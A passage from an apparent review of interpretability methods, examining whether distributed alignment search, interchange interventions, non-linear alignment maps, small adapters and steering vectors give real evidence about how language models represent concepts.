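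Wu and colleagues also point out that hidden states naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected component. They add that interchange interventions, by construction, produce only states that real inputs produce. This is true when the whole state is copied, but copying part of a state can produce one that no input does, such as (3, 2, 1) in the small network.

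Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The intervention with the 46.7 per cent effect had an interchange intervention accuracy of only 4.2 per cent, which they would interpret as a failure to find anything. Log-odds can change by a large percentage when nothing important changes. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds halve and the answer stays the same. However, GPT-2 usually gave the right name a much higher probability than that. Its average log-odds of about 3.5 correspond to odds of 33 to 1, and removing 46.7 per cent brings them down to about 6 to 1. So the effect was substantial, although nobody following normal practice would have claimed to have found a causal variable with 4.2 per cent accuracy.

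Makelov and colleagues also trained directions that made GPT-2 XL replace one fact with another, fitting each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that DAS, like any trained model, needs many training examples and separate test examples. A direction fitted to one pair supports only the trivial hypothesis that the network returns the source input's answer. This criticism is fair, and it applies equally to steering vectors trained on one example.

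One could also describe the same result as two real signals about the name's position that cancel out in the MLP block, with DAS copying only one of them. The small network fits this description, because copying along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds 4 to the output and copying along (1, −1, 0)/√2 subtracts 4. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden layer can make the illusory direction look like the faithful one. But they think cancellation is unlikely in real models, because it would have to happen in nearly every MLP block between a component that writes the information and one that reads it. Wu and colleagues would consider well-supported examples interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

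On either description, the whole block doesn't shift the answer the way the learned direction does. The 46.7 per cent is therefore poor evidence that GPT-2 relies on this block to pass on the name's position. The reply gives good reasons to study what a network can do with such a state, but it doesn't support the claim that GPT-2 relies on the block here.

### States the network never produces

Copying only part of a state often creates a combination that no input would produce. Grant and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which a network's natural states fill a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the rightmost point and the second from the topmost gives a point outside the circle, r√2 from its centre. They also measured departures from natural states in language models for three common methods, including DAS and mean-difference vectors.

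Some departures are harmless. Copying the third unit of the small network gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, but the output ignores the first unit, so the mismatch doesn't matter. Others activate parts of the network that are normally silent. In one example from Grant and colleagues, a hidden unit computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Class A has the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs zero for all four. The mean-difference vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, and this alone makes the network answer A. When the same vector is added to the second B state, the network answers A through a different unit, which it also uses for real members of class A. So even a vector computed without training can work by a normal route on one input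 and an abnormal route on another.

Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. How the answer changed may not matter for a control claim, but it matters a great deal for a use claim, because a route that is inactive on all natural inputs can't explain the network's ordinary behaviour. An abnormal state may also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, the same patch produces a third answer when one additional input is slightly higher.

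Grant and colleagues reduce the departures by adding a term to the DAS loss that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended values of the variables. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight made the patched states more natural without lowering accuracy. They caution that the term makes hidden routes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

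It is hard to know how often real interventions use hidden routes, because nobody has a list of a real network's routes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore added artificial routes to four language models and set their thresholds so that no test sentence activated them. They then trained DAS directions to change whether the model continued a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". For three of the four kinds of artificial route, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful interventions got most of their effect from the added route.

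The share of successes that depended mainly on the planted route was much lower where the model's own signal was strong. On subject-verb agreement, it was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2, though it reached 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. A patched state's distance from natural states was a poor warning sign of this dependence. On the "he" or "she" task, patched states that needed the planted route to succeed tended to be closer to natural states than those that succeeded without needing it.

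In the original models, without planted pathways, Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem. At most 0.8 per cent of successes with standard interventions, including DAS, depended on MLP units outside their normal range. The same check detected 80 to 94 per cent of the cases that used the three kinds of planted pathway that were easier to see, so the result is good evidence against hidden pathways of those kinds. But it detected at most 2.6 per cent of cases when each unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. It also covered only MLP units at the final token, not attention.

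### When a part has more effect than the whole

In published results, changing a learned part of a hidden state often affects the output more than changing the whole state does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask whether the extra effect comes from the network or from the training objective. They use whole-state patching as the reference because it transfers everything the network computed at that location and requires no training.

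Their measure is the change in the log-odds of the source answer over the base answer. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient, which gives the change in the log-odds per unit of movement along each coordinate. To first order, copying the whole state has the effect w·Δ, and copying along a direction d of length one has the effect

(w·d)(d·Δ)

For any complete set of directions at right angles to each other, these effects add up to w·Δ. One direction's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the other effects together have the opposite sign.

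If the gradient is (3, −1) and the state change is (1, 1), copying the first coordinate has an effect of 3, copying the second has an effect of −1, and copying both has an effect of 2. Copying only the first has a larger effect than copying both because it leaves out the second coordinate's negative effect, which is also part of what the network does.

Training can go further still, because it is free to choose a slanted direction. The largest possible effect of a single direction is

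½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

or about 3.24 here, and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between w and Δ. The other direction then contributes −1.24. Neither of these need correspond to anything the network treats as a unit.

The best direction can have a larger effect than the whole state change, even without a separate mechanism. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with gradient (1, 1) and state change (1, 0), so the input doesn't affect the second coordinate. Applying the whole change has an effect of 1, but the best direction reaches 1.207 because it also moves the second coordinate. With gradient (0, 1) and the same state change, the whole change has no effect, while the best direction has an effect of ½. This is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, since the direction combines a coordinate that varies but has no effect with one that has an effect but doesn't vary.

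Comparing effect sizes can't detect every illusion. In the three-unit network, the diagonal has an effect of 4, the same as the whole state. It can also flag directions that seem sound. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted scored 140.7 per cent, more than the whole state's 123.6.

### How the objective decides the size of the effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz sort training objectives into three classes by what they reward. An effect-seeking objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. The usual DAS loss is in this class because it reaches zero only when the patched network gives the desired answer with probability 1, which even copying the whole state rarely achieves. A target-aimed objective is lowest at a chosen effect. One example is the squared distance from the effect of changing the entire input. A representation-only objective does not depend on the effect of the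 intervention. Mean-difference vectors and probe directions come from objectives of this class.

The classes are easiest to compare at the readout, the final token's hidden state after the last layer. Everything that reaches the output passes through this state, so copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this the total effect, T. They trained single directions at the readout in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks covering grammar, sentiment, facts and names.

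With the usual loss, the effect of DAS exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model. When DAS runs started from the same random directions but used a squared error aimed at T, the median effect differed from T by only 3 per cent. Only the loss had changed, so it must explain most of the excess.

On tasks with two possible answers, they could predict the largest possible effect before training. If θ is the angle between w and the average state change, the maximum is

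½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives about 3.3. In all but one model, which caps its outputs, the prediction was typically within 6 per cent of the measured maximum. Testing on new prompts doesn't solve the problem. On a set of factual questions, DAS exceeded T on held-out prompts in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could.

CDAS, a variant of DAS that Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026, changes the objective in another way. As Tanyel and Ayvaz describe it, CDAS still copies a learned part of the state, but trains the patched network to match the source run's probabilities for every possible next token. Bao and colleagues argue that simply raising one answer's probability encourages overfitting. CDAS removed most of the excess at the readout, where its median effect was between 0.91 and 1.06 times T.

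CDAS has the wrong training target for supporting a claim that the network uses a direction. It trains the intervention to reproduce the source run's whole output, but a single hidden state inside the network usually carries only part of the information that reaches the output. In six models with up to one billion parameters, Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,630 places where whole-state patching had no clear positive effect, even when they combined it with a patch elsewhere in the same layer. CDAS directions had a clear effect at 3,720 of these places, and ordinary DAS directions did at 4,300.

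The maps of these six models covered 18,221 places that the change of input could reach, each defined by a layer and a part of the sentence. DAS had a clearly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. Where whole-state patching had no clear effect, the effect of DAS was usually small, with a median of 0.04 T, and it was below 0.43 T at nine in ten of these places. The gap could be large where whole-state patching had a small but clear effect. In one task, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a short film review containing the verb "cherished". Copying the whole state at that verb in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 T, and a DAS direction at the same place moved it by 0.86 T.

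Much of the excess over whole-state patching comes through attention. A learned direction can make the final token attend to a word it would otherwise mostly ignore. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held later attention patterns at their values from the unpatched run, 58 per cent of the excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90 per cent of its effect. Liu and Chen checked only MLP units, which may be why they found so few abnormal routes in unmodified models.

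Training with a squared error whose target was the effect of whole-state patching at each place, instead of T, removed most of the excess inside the network too. Mean-difference vectors, which are not trained on the output, also stayed close to that effect on most tasks.

### What this changes in a published ranking

CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, uses 29 grammatical tasks to rank seven ways of finding a concept in a network. DAS came first, and the paper concluded that DAS consistently finds the features with the strongest causal effect. But DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching in the same benchmark.

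Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the released code swapped the base and source token positions, which affected 19 of the tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS exceeded whole-state patching in all 90 published results, and the other methods did so in only 76 of 600. After they corrected the code, mean-difference vectors and probes came close to whole-state patching on the 19 affected tasks, and DAS remained above it.

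They then rebuilt the benchmark's maps for six models and measured whole-state patching at the places where DAS did best. Whole-state patching had about the same effect there as at its own best places, so DAS's lead didn't come from finding better places. CausalGym's account of how one model passes grammatical information from word to word still held up, so the comparison undermines the ranking of methods more than the findings about the network.

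Accuracy scores can hide the problem, because two interventions that always produce the right answer get the same score even if one changes the log-odds three times as much. At the readout, DAS and whole-state patching both reached 100 per cent accuracy in 317 of the 1,103 cases where DAS had the larger effect.

### A check to report with each learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check in three steps:

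1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever gives more.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses the place.

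They also recommend repeating the measurement with attention held fixed to see how much of the learned effect depends on changes in attention. The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no further training. The table gives some of their results for the film review, with effects expressed as multiples of T.

| Place | DAS | Whole state | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | No excess |
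| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | No excess |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | Large excess, mostly through attention |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | No evidence that the network uses the place |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | Large excess, none through attention |

The network may still use the place when the whole-state column is zero. Two real contributions may cancel out, or the network may hold copies of the information in several other places, while the reference allows for only one other place in the same layer. A ratio of one also doesn't mean that the learned direction is the right one, as the diagonal in the three-unit network shows. The check is most useful for keeping us from treating a large number as strong evidence when most of it comes from the objective.

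### Vectors trained only to raise an output

A steering vector trained to make polite replies more likely is also optimized for its effect on the output, and it has more freedom than DAS. To first order, adding a vector v changes the output by w·v, where w is the gradient, so the best v of a given length points along w. This choice does not depend on how hidden states differ between polite and rude texts. DAS needs some natural difference along its direction, because it can only copy differences that already exist.

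In the example with gradient (0, 1) and state change (1, 0), the best DAS direction must include some of the first coordinate and reaches an effect of ½. A steering vector can be (0, 1), which has an effect of 1 although no input changes the second coordinate. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested interchanges, not steering, so their figures don't show how often trained steering vectors do this. But the cause of the excess, an objective that keeps rewarding a larger effect, applies to steering vectors too.

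An experimenter could also use whole-state patching to test a politeness vector. She would take pairs of polite and rude conversations, copy the whole hidden state from one to the other at the layer where she adds the vector, and measure how much the replies change. She would then copy only the component along her vector. If copying the whole state changes the replies but copying the component does not, the layer carries information about politeness, but the vector probably works by changing hidden states in a way that ordinary conversations don't. If neither copy has any effect, the vector's success is not evidence that the network uses that layer for politeness.

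She could instead train the vector to match the effect of whole-state patching. This would prevent an inflated result, but the match would not be evidence for a use claim, because she trained the vector to produce it. The evidence would come from the whole-state measurement, which she had before training. The effect of a mean-difference vector is more informative because the vector is not optimized for a particular effect on the output, though it can also activate a normally silent unit.

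## Would the same training succeed on a network that knows nothing?

Whole-state patching compares a learned intervention with what the same network does on its own. Another check is to use the same procedure to train the same kind of intervention on a copy of the network that still has its random starting weights and so has learned nothing. If the intervention works about as well on the untrained copy, its success on the trained model is poor evidence of what the model learned.

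Researchers can use this control to test two inferences. The first is that a model with a high interchange score implements a certain algorithm. The second is that a model already had an ability if training a tiny adapter is enough to produce it.

### A map from any network to any algorithm

DAS chooses which coordinates to exchange by rotating the hidden state, but matching a network to an algorithm doesn't have to involve a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed any invertible function φ, called an alignment map:

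h → φ⁻¹(φ(h) with some coordinates taken from φ(s))

As before, h and s are the hidden states on the base and source inputs. Sutter and colleagues proved that with no restriction on φ, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the same task. For every such pair, some φ makes all the interchanges come out as the algorithm predicts. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
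2. Different inputs give different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Its layers can hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption is mild, since Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights meets it with probability one if we ignore rounding. They think the third assumption usually holds in practice, although it can fail in theory.

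The algorithm for the sentences about Mary and John, which first finds the position of the repeated name, shows why the theorem is true. Every sentence has its own hidden state, so φ can act as a lookup table that identifies the sentence from h, writes the position of the repeated name in one coordinate and keeps everything else in the others. After the exchange, the coordinates describe a combination such as "these two names, with the position from the other sentence". The inverse map only has to send this combination to some hidden state that leads to the name the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists, so the exchange can produce the predicted name even if the network never computed the position.

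The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent would find it or that it would work on inputs outside the training data. It also doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't satisfy its fifth assumption, so the evidence about them comes from experiments.

### Interchange scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues began with a small network of three layers, each with 16 units. It takes two pairs of short vectors and must output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The candidate algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. The interchange score fell sharply in the third layer with a rotation but was nearly perfect in every layer with a non-linear map, so whether the network still appears to keep the two comparisons separate in the third layer depends on the choice of map. The most complex map also scored over 80 per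 cent on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50.

Sutter and colleagues' maps didn't succeed with every algorithm. For an algorithm that stores a copy of the first vector, the map scored near 50 per cent on the trained network. It could not fit its own training data when there were 1.28 million examples, but it fitted over 99 per cent of the data when there were 1,000. They conclude that the map was too small for the complicated function that the proof requires.

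They then tested four Pythia language models, which have 31 million to 410 million parameters and public copies from many stages of training. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, which only the two larger models ever learn to do. With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of all four sizes with 100 per cent interchange accuracy. It also matched the two small trained models, which can't do the task, though less well than their untrained copies.

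The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before the model's training began. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later, and rotations came close only at the end. The map needed for a match therefore became simpler as the model learned the task, which is some reason to take a match with a simple map more seriously than one with a complex map. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't formally justify it. The rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of a task.

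Their most useful control is in an appendix. In the main experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they found no match on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with complex maps. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the rotation scored fairly high. The 100 per cent score on untrained models therefore seems to depend on the map having seen those names. That score is good evidence against trusting results on familiar names, but much weaker evidence that interchange scores can't distinguish trained models from untrained ones.

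A failed search is not conclusive either. Sutter and colleagues repeated the main experiment on five versions of this model trained from different random starts, and for one of them they found no match under any map. They suspect they had not tuned the map's training well enough.

This control has also exposed weaknesses in sparse autoencoders, a tool that doesn't use interchanges. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic scores for how easy the autoencoders' directions are to interpret were similar for trained and random models. Earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference, so the result may depend on the model or the score.

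### Should researchers restrict the map?

One reply is that researchers can restrict which maps they allow. Most published alignments use rotations or other linear functions, and the theorem doesn't apply to those. But this restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly. The assumption is plausible because later layers can easily read a variable that lies along a fixed direction. Geiger and colleagues know of no large pretrained language model in which a causal variable has been found to be stored non-linearly, though they cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. A search limited to rotations will miss any variable that a model stores this way.

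Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. Geiger and colleagues propose that a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps. They accept even the most permissive version as a minimal definition, since any successful map lets an experimenter control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. Researchers usually want to predict how a model will behave on inputs they haven't tried or after further training. An algorithm is reliable for that only if the map picks out something that is part of how the network itself works.

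This makes generalisation the main test, and the experiment with new names is a good example. Geiger and colleagues also point out that the maps guaranteed by the theorem were hard to learn. This was so for the algorithm that copies the first vector, but not for the sentence task, where the maps reached 100 per cent on random networks.

The three conditions for representation (information, use and possible error) don't exclude contrived maps by themselves. Suppose a network compares pairs of faces and is wrong about one pair. We could say that it misrepresents those two faces as the same, or that it correctly implements a slightly different algorithm, with an exception for that pair. We can call the answer an error only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, even though the other one fits the network better. Geiger and colleagues defend this preference by arguing that simple algorithms tend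 to predict more.

Another option is to limit the map's complexity directly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations using linear maps that can't make any vector longer. This prevents a map from magnifying a tiny difference between hidden states until that difference controls the output. Researchers still have to judge how much complexity to allow, a question the dispute over probes didn't settle.

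### False matches with linear maps

Limiting the map to linear functions doesn't completely solve the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, invented a false rule of English in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but they trained an interchange that made a Pythia model with a billion parameters behave as if it did. The map was a rotation followed by an unrestricted linear function of just two coordinates, which could stretch and skew them. Copying one of the resulting coordinates from a sentence about a woman made plural verbs much more likely. A rotation alone had a weaker effect.

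The trained map had joined two unrelated directions, one that separates men from women and one that controls whether the next verb is plural. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that such a linear map exists whenever one direction controls the output and another separates two groups of inputs widely enough, relative to the variation within each group. The map turns a difference between the groups into a push along the controlling direction. The push must be strong enough to change the output when the groups differ and too weak to change it when they don't. A similar theorem holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

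The other main example is a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, unlike the rule about women and plural verbs, which nobody would propose as a real one. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and it might do so by computing whether to carry a one. In 27 + 64, the units add up to more than nine, so the tens digit goes up by one. If an experimenter copies in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't produce this change, but the slightly more flexible map could.

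In a plot of the map's two coordinates, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that changed the model's answer by ten. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions lined up. Removing both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1 on average. The model apparently needs this subspace very little for addition, though the small drop doesn't prove that it never uses it, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Stronger evidence is that similar maps could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no method of addition would do.

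A random network is a poor control for this kind of error. The false match depends on a direction that really controls verbs or digits, and the model acquired that direction in training. The same map could therefore fail on an untrained copy and still be spurious on the trained model. A better control is to try to match the trained model to an absurd algorithm, using the same class of maps. If the absurd algorithm scores about as well as the serious one, the score is no reason to believe the serious one.

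Even when a match is real, agreement under interventions doesn't by itself determine where in the network each variable is represented, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

### The argument from a small adapter

When TinyLoRA improves a model at school word problems by training only 13 numbers, many people would conclude that the model could already solve them. The argument can be set out in three steps:

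1. The adapter holds few bits.
2. The skill needs many bits.
3. So the skill was already in the frozen model.

Morris and colleagues offer a similar explanation of their result, but only as a theory. Whether the argument works depends on what a small trained part can do in a network that has learned nothing.

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the 25 million random weights in a two-layer transformer and trained only the token and position vectors at the input and the matrix that turns the last hidden state into an output. The network learned four tasks to 100 per cent accuracy on test data: adding numbers modulo 199 (starting again from zero after 198), adding ten-digit numbers, finding the value that had followed a given marker earlier in a sequence, and judging whether parentheses were balanced.

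With both its input and output ends trained, the network scored 100 per cent on addition modulo 199 for pairs of numbers it hadn't seen in training, so it hadn't just memorised answers. Training the output matrix alone, which amounts to a linear probe on a random network, gave 47.9 per cent on the training pairs and 0.4 per cent on new ones, no better than guessing. A trained input can thus make a frozen network carry out a computation that a probe couldn't have found in it beforehand.

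The table compares the number of trained values in these experiments with TinyLoRA's 13.

| Frozen network and task | Trained numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random transformer, balanced parentheses (position vectors also frozen) | 8,192 | 100% |
| Random transformer, ten-digit addition | 104,448 | 100% |
| Random transformer, addition modulo 199 | 203,776 | 100% |
| Random transformer, value after a marker | 626,688 | 100% |
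| Random transformer, simple stories | About 10 million | Mostly grammatical, little sense |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, school word problems | 13 | From 76% to 91% |

The smallest trained part that succeeded on a random network was about 630 times the size of the TinyLoRA, and it did so on the easiest task. A simplified transformer without normal attention scored 97 per cent on the parentheses. These results don't show that 13 numbers could teach a random network anything. They are more relevant to larger interventions. The vectors that Meral and colleagues fitted to an image generator contain 288,768 numbers, well within the range in the table. These vectors are small compared with the frozen network, but that alone is not a reason to think that the network already had the ability.

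Zhong and Andreas also describe an intermediate case, called reprogramming, in which engineers reuse a trained network for an unrelated task by adding simple trained layers around it. They trace the technique to Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein. The network has learned a great deal, but not the new task, so success there is another reason not to infer that a model could already do a task just because a small change was enough.

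### Do few bits in the adapter mean many in the model?

The first premise is secure for TinyLoRA, whose 13 numbers can store at most 208 bits, clearly too few for the solutions to thousands of word problems. When Zhong and Andreas tested how well transformers could memorise arbitrary associations, a smaller random transformer stored about 0.41 bits per trained number and a fully trained transformer stored 2.88. These rates may not apply to TinyLoRA, which has a different form. The premise is much less secure for the 8,192 numbers in the table. At 16 bits each, they take up 131,072 bits, which is ample for a short algorithm.

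The second premise is harder to assess, because the number of bits a skill needs depends on the network. Training a network from scratch to solve word problems takes a vast amount of information about English and arithmetic. Improving a model that already solves 76 per cent of the problems may take very little, for instance if the improvement comes from longer answers. The adapter only has to supply the improvement, so the second premise is true of the whole skill but may be false of what training added.

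Some skills also need fewer bits than we might expect. Zhong and Andreas show that a transformer can do each of their four tasks using only a few dimensions of its hidden state. A wide random network contains many combinations of directions, and training its input and output layers can select one in which the random layers happen to perform the right computation. On addition modulo 199, the random network scored 1.3 per cent with 16-dimensional hidden states and 100 per cent with 1,024 dimensions. Random networks also did much worse when Zhong and Andreas trained them to imitate other networks whose computations needed more dimensions.

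Random networks do less well on skills that require a lot of specific knowledge. On simple stories, a random transformer with about 10 million trained parameters predicted the text no better than a fully trained one with about 0.7 million. The random layers contributed little, presumably because they contained no facts about words or stories. The argument from a small adapter is therefore stronger for skills that depend on a lot of knowledge than for short, regular procedures.

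If both premises are true, the frozen model supplied most of what the skill requires, but this doesn't show that it had the skill. A random transformer supplies the layers that an addition network needs, but nobody would normally say that it can add.

### Three meanings of "already there"

Zhong and Andreas write that "the randomly initialized model can already perform the target task", given a suitable encoding of inputs and outputs. This use of "already" is coherent, but most people mean something else when they say that training brought out an ability. There are at least three possible meanings, and each needs a different test.

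In the strongest sense, the unmodified model already produces the behaviour on some samples. To test this, an experimenter takes the problems that only the adapted model solves and gives the original model many attempts at each. If it succeeds with probability p on one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem that a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving on each attempt looks unsolvable after a handful of attempts, but 300 attempts would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The experimenter should also check the working, because with enough attempts a model will sometimes get the right number by luck.

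A model may also have an ability that appears only under a different prompt. The control for this is to search for a better prompt while limiting how much information it can carry. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 13-token prompt carries at most about 216 bits, almost the same as the 13-parameter update. If such a prompt worked as well as the adapter, that would be strong evidence that the model could already solve the problems. Morris and colleagues give two baselines for the untrained model, and the gap between them suggests that a better prompt might achieve much of the gain, unless the gap comes from grading.

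In the weakest sense, a model has an ability if a small change to the network could build that ability from parts already there. A successful small adapter shows only that the model has the ability in this sense, because the adapter is itself such a change. It doesn't show that the model ever behaves that way without the adapter. If a random network also has the ability in this sense, then having it is no evidence of what a model learned in training. To show that pretraining supplied the parts, an experimenter has to train the same adapter, with the same data and budget, on networks without that pretraining and show that it fails.

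Reinforcement learning provides separate evidence for the strongest sense. In the policy-gradient methods that Morris and colleagues describe, the reward multiplies each attempt's contribution to the update, so if every attempt earns zero, the update is zero. If training on right-or-wrong rewards succeeds, then the model must have gotten some training problems right at the start, whatever the adapter's size. It may still have been unable to solve some of the test problems that it solved after training.

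For the same reason, repeating the experiment on a random network with reinforcement learning would be uninformative. The network would write nonsense, earn no rewards and learn nothing, even if some setting of the 13 numbers would have worked. Training on written solutions would avoid this problem, but with only 13 trained numbers, it improved even the pretrained model much less than reinforcement learning did, so there would be a smaller gain to compare the random network against.

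Morris and colleagues did vary the frozen model in a more limited way. The advantages they found for larger models and for Qwen over Llama fit the idea that the adapter draws on knowledge from pretraining. The effect of size is ambiguous, however, because wider random transformers also did much better than narrow ones, without any pretraining. (Widening them also increased the number of trained values, so the comparison isn't exact.)

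Better controls would change what a model has learned while keeping its size and design the same. An experimenter could train the same adapter on checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, or on a model whose pretraining data contained no worked mathematics. For a politeness vector, a random network would be too easy a control, since it can't write a sentence at all. A model that writes fluently but was pretrained on very few courteous exchanges would be a much harder test. If a vector trained on the same replies made that model just as polite, the politeness would probably have come from the replies.

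## Does an intervention that works reveal how the model represents a concept?

Under the identity claim, the model represents politeness with one particular direction. A vector that makes replies polite supports this claim only if most other vectors would have failed. Researchers have found hundreds of equally effective alternatives in at least one model.

### Eight hundred ways to make a model write code

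In 2024 a researcher found more than 800 steering vectors, all at right angles to one another, that each make Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat write computer code. The model's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions.

The work began with an unsupervised search, which doesn't target any particular behaviour. The search adds a vector of fixed length to the hidden states at layer 8 and uses gradient descent to adjust the vector so that the hidden states at layer 16 change as much as possible. It then looks for another such vector at right angles to the first, and so on. Someone has to read the steered replies to learn what each vector does, which can take a while. According to *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a companion piece to the paper by Dunefsky and Cohan, the inventors of the search went through 32 vectors to find two with the effect they wanted.

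One of the vectors found in this way made the model answer in Python. The researcher then trained new vectors to copy its effect. Each was trained on one prompt to match the average hidden state that the Python vector had produced at layer 16. After every gradient step, the program removed the new vector's components along the Python vector and any copies already found, so each copy was perpendicular to all the earlier vectors, apart from rounding errors.

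The procedure produced 1,558 vectors before they shrank to zero. Most of the vectors up to the high 800s made the model write code, usually in Python but sometimes in another language such as JavaScript. The later ones mostly had other effects or none. The researcher judged this mainly from replies to a single request, though the effect also appeared on other kinds of prompt. The generated vectors were about 20 units long, compared with 7 for the original, and stopped working when the researcher shortened them to 7.

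If the model has one direction for code, at most one of these vectors can lie along it. People who discussed the result suggested that each vector might contain a little of that one true direction, d. Geometry limits how much. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the cosines between d and a set of vectors at right angles to each other, then

c₁² + c₂² + … ≤ 1

So 800 vectors that contain equal shares of d can each have a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A vector of length 20 with that cosine would still push the hidden state 0.7 units along d. The original vector, at length 7, would give the same push with a cosine of 0.1. This would explain why the copies had to be longer.

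In 2,048 dimensions, roughly one in twenty random vectors of length 20 has at least that much of d in it. If the explanation is right, those vectors should make the model write code, unless the rest of the vector disrupts the model in some way that training avoids. Averaging the copies is a better test. The average of twenty copies has as much of d as a typical copy and much less of everything else, so it should work at least as well. But with the average, the model gave its ordinary reply. Averages stretched to the length of the individual copies did produce code. The copies therefore seem to have something in common, but their effect can't depend only on how far they push along one direction.

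Another suggestion was that the layers in between send all these vectors to nearly the same place. One participant found that the hidden states at layer 16 did point in much the same direction under different code vectors, but not under random ones. This explains little, because the researcher had trained the copies to match at layer 16. The match must depend on nonlinear processing, because if the layers in between were linear, the plain averages would have ended up in the same place too.

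The researcher proposed two further explanations. The model may represent a common concept like code many times over, or the copies may push its hidden states in ways that ordinary text never does. One could distinguish these explanations by letting the model write code without steering and checking whether its hidden states lie along any of the copies, but not by further steering.

### Can outputs single out one vector?

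Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that there will always be many equivalent vectors. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in the model's logits (its raw scores for every possible next token) per unit of change in the hidden state. For a small strength α, adding a vector v changes the logits by about αJv. Now suppose that some other vector n has no effect, so that Jn = 0. Then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

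and v + n does exactly what v does. The vectors with no effect make up the null space of J. If it contains anything but zero, it contains infinitely many vectors, and no observation of the output could distinguish v from all the others.

The algebra is right for one prompt, but J changes from prompt to prompt, and Venkatesh and Kurapath count two vectors as equivalent only if the outputs match on every prompt. So n would have to be in the null space of J for every prompt. For example, a model might have hidden states with three coordinates and an output that depends on the first coordinate for one prompt, the second for another and the third for a third. Each prompt has a plane of changes with no effect, but only the zero vector has no effect on all three. In such a model, the outputs would determine v uniquely.

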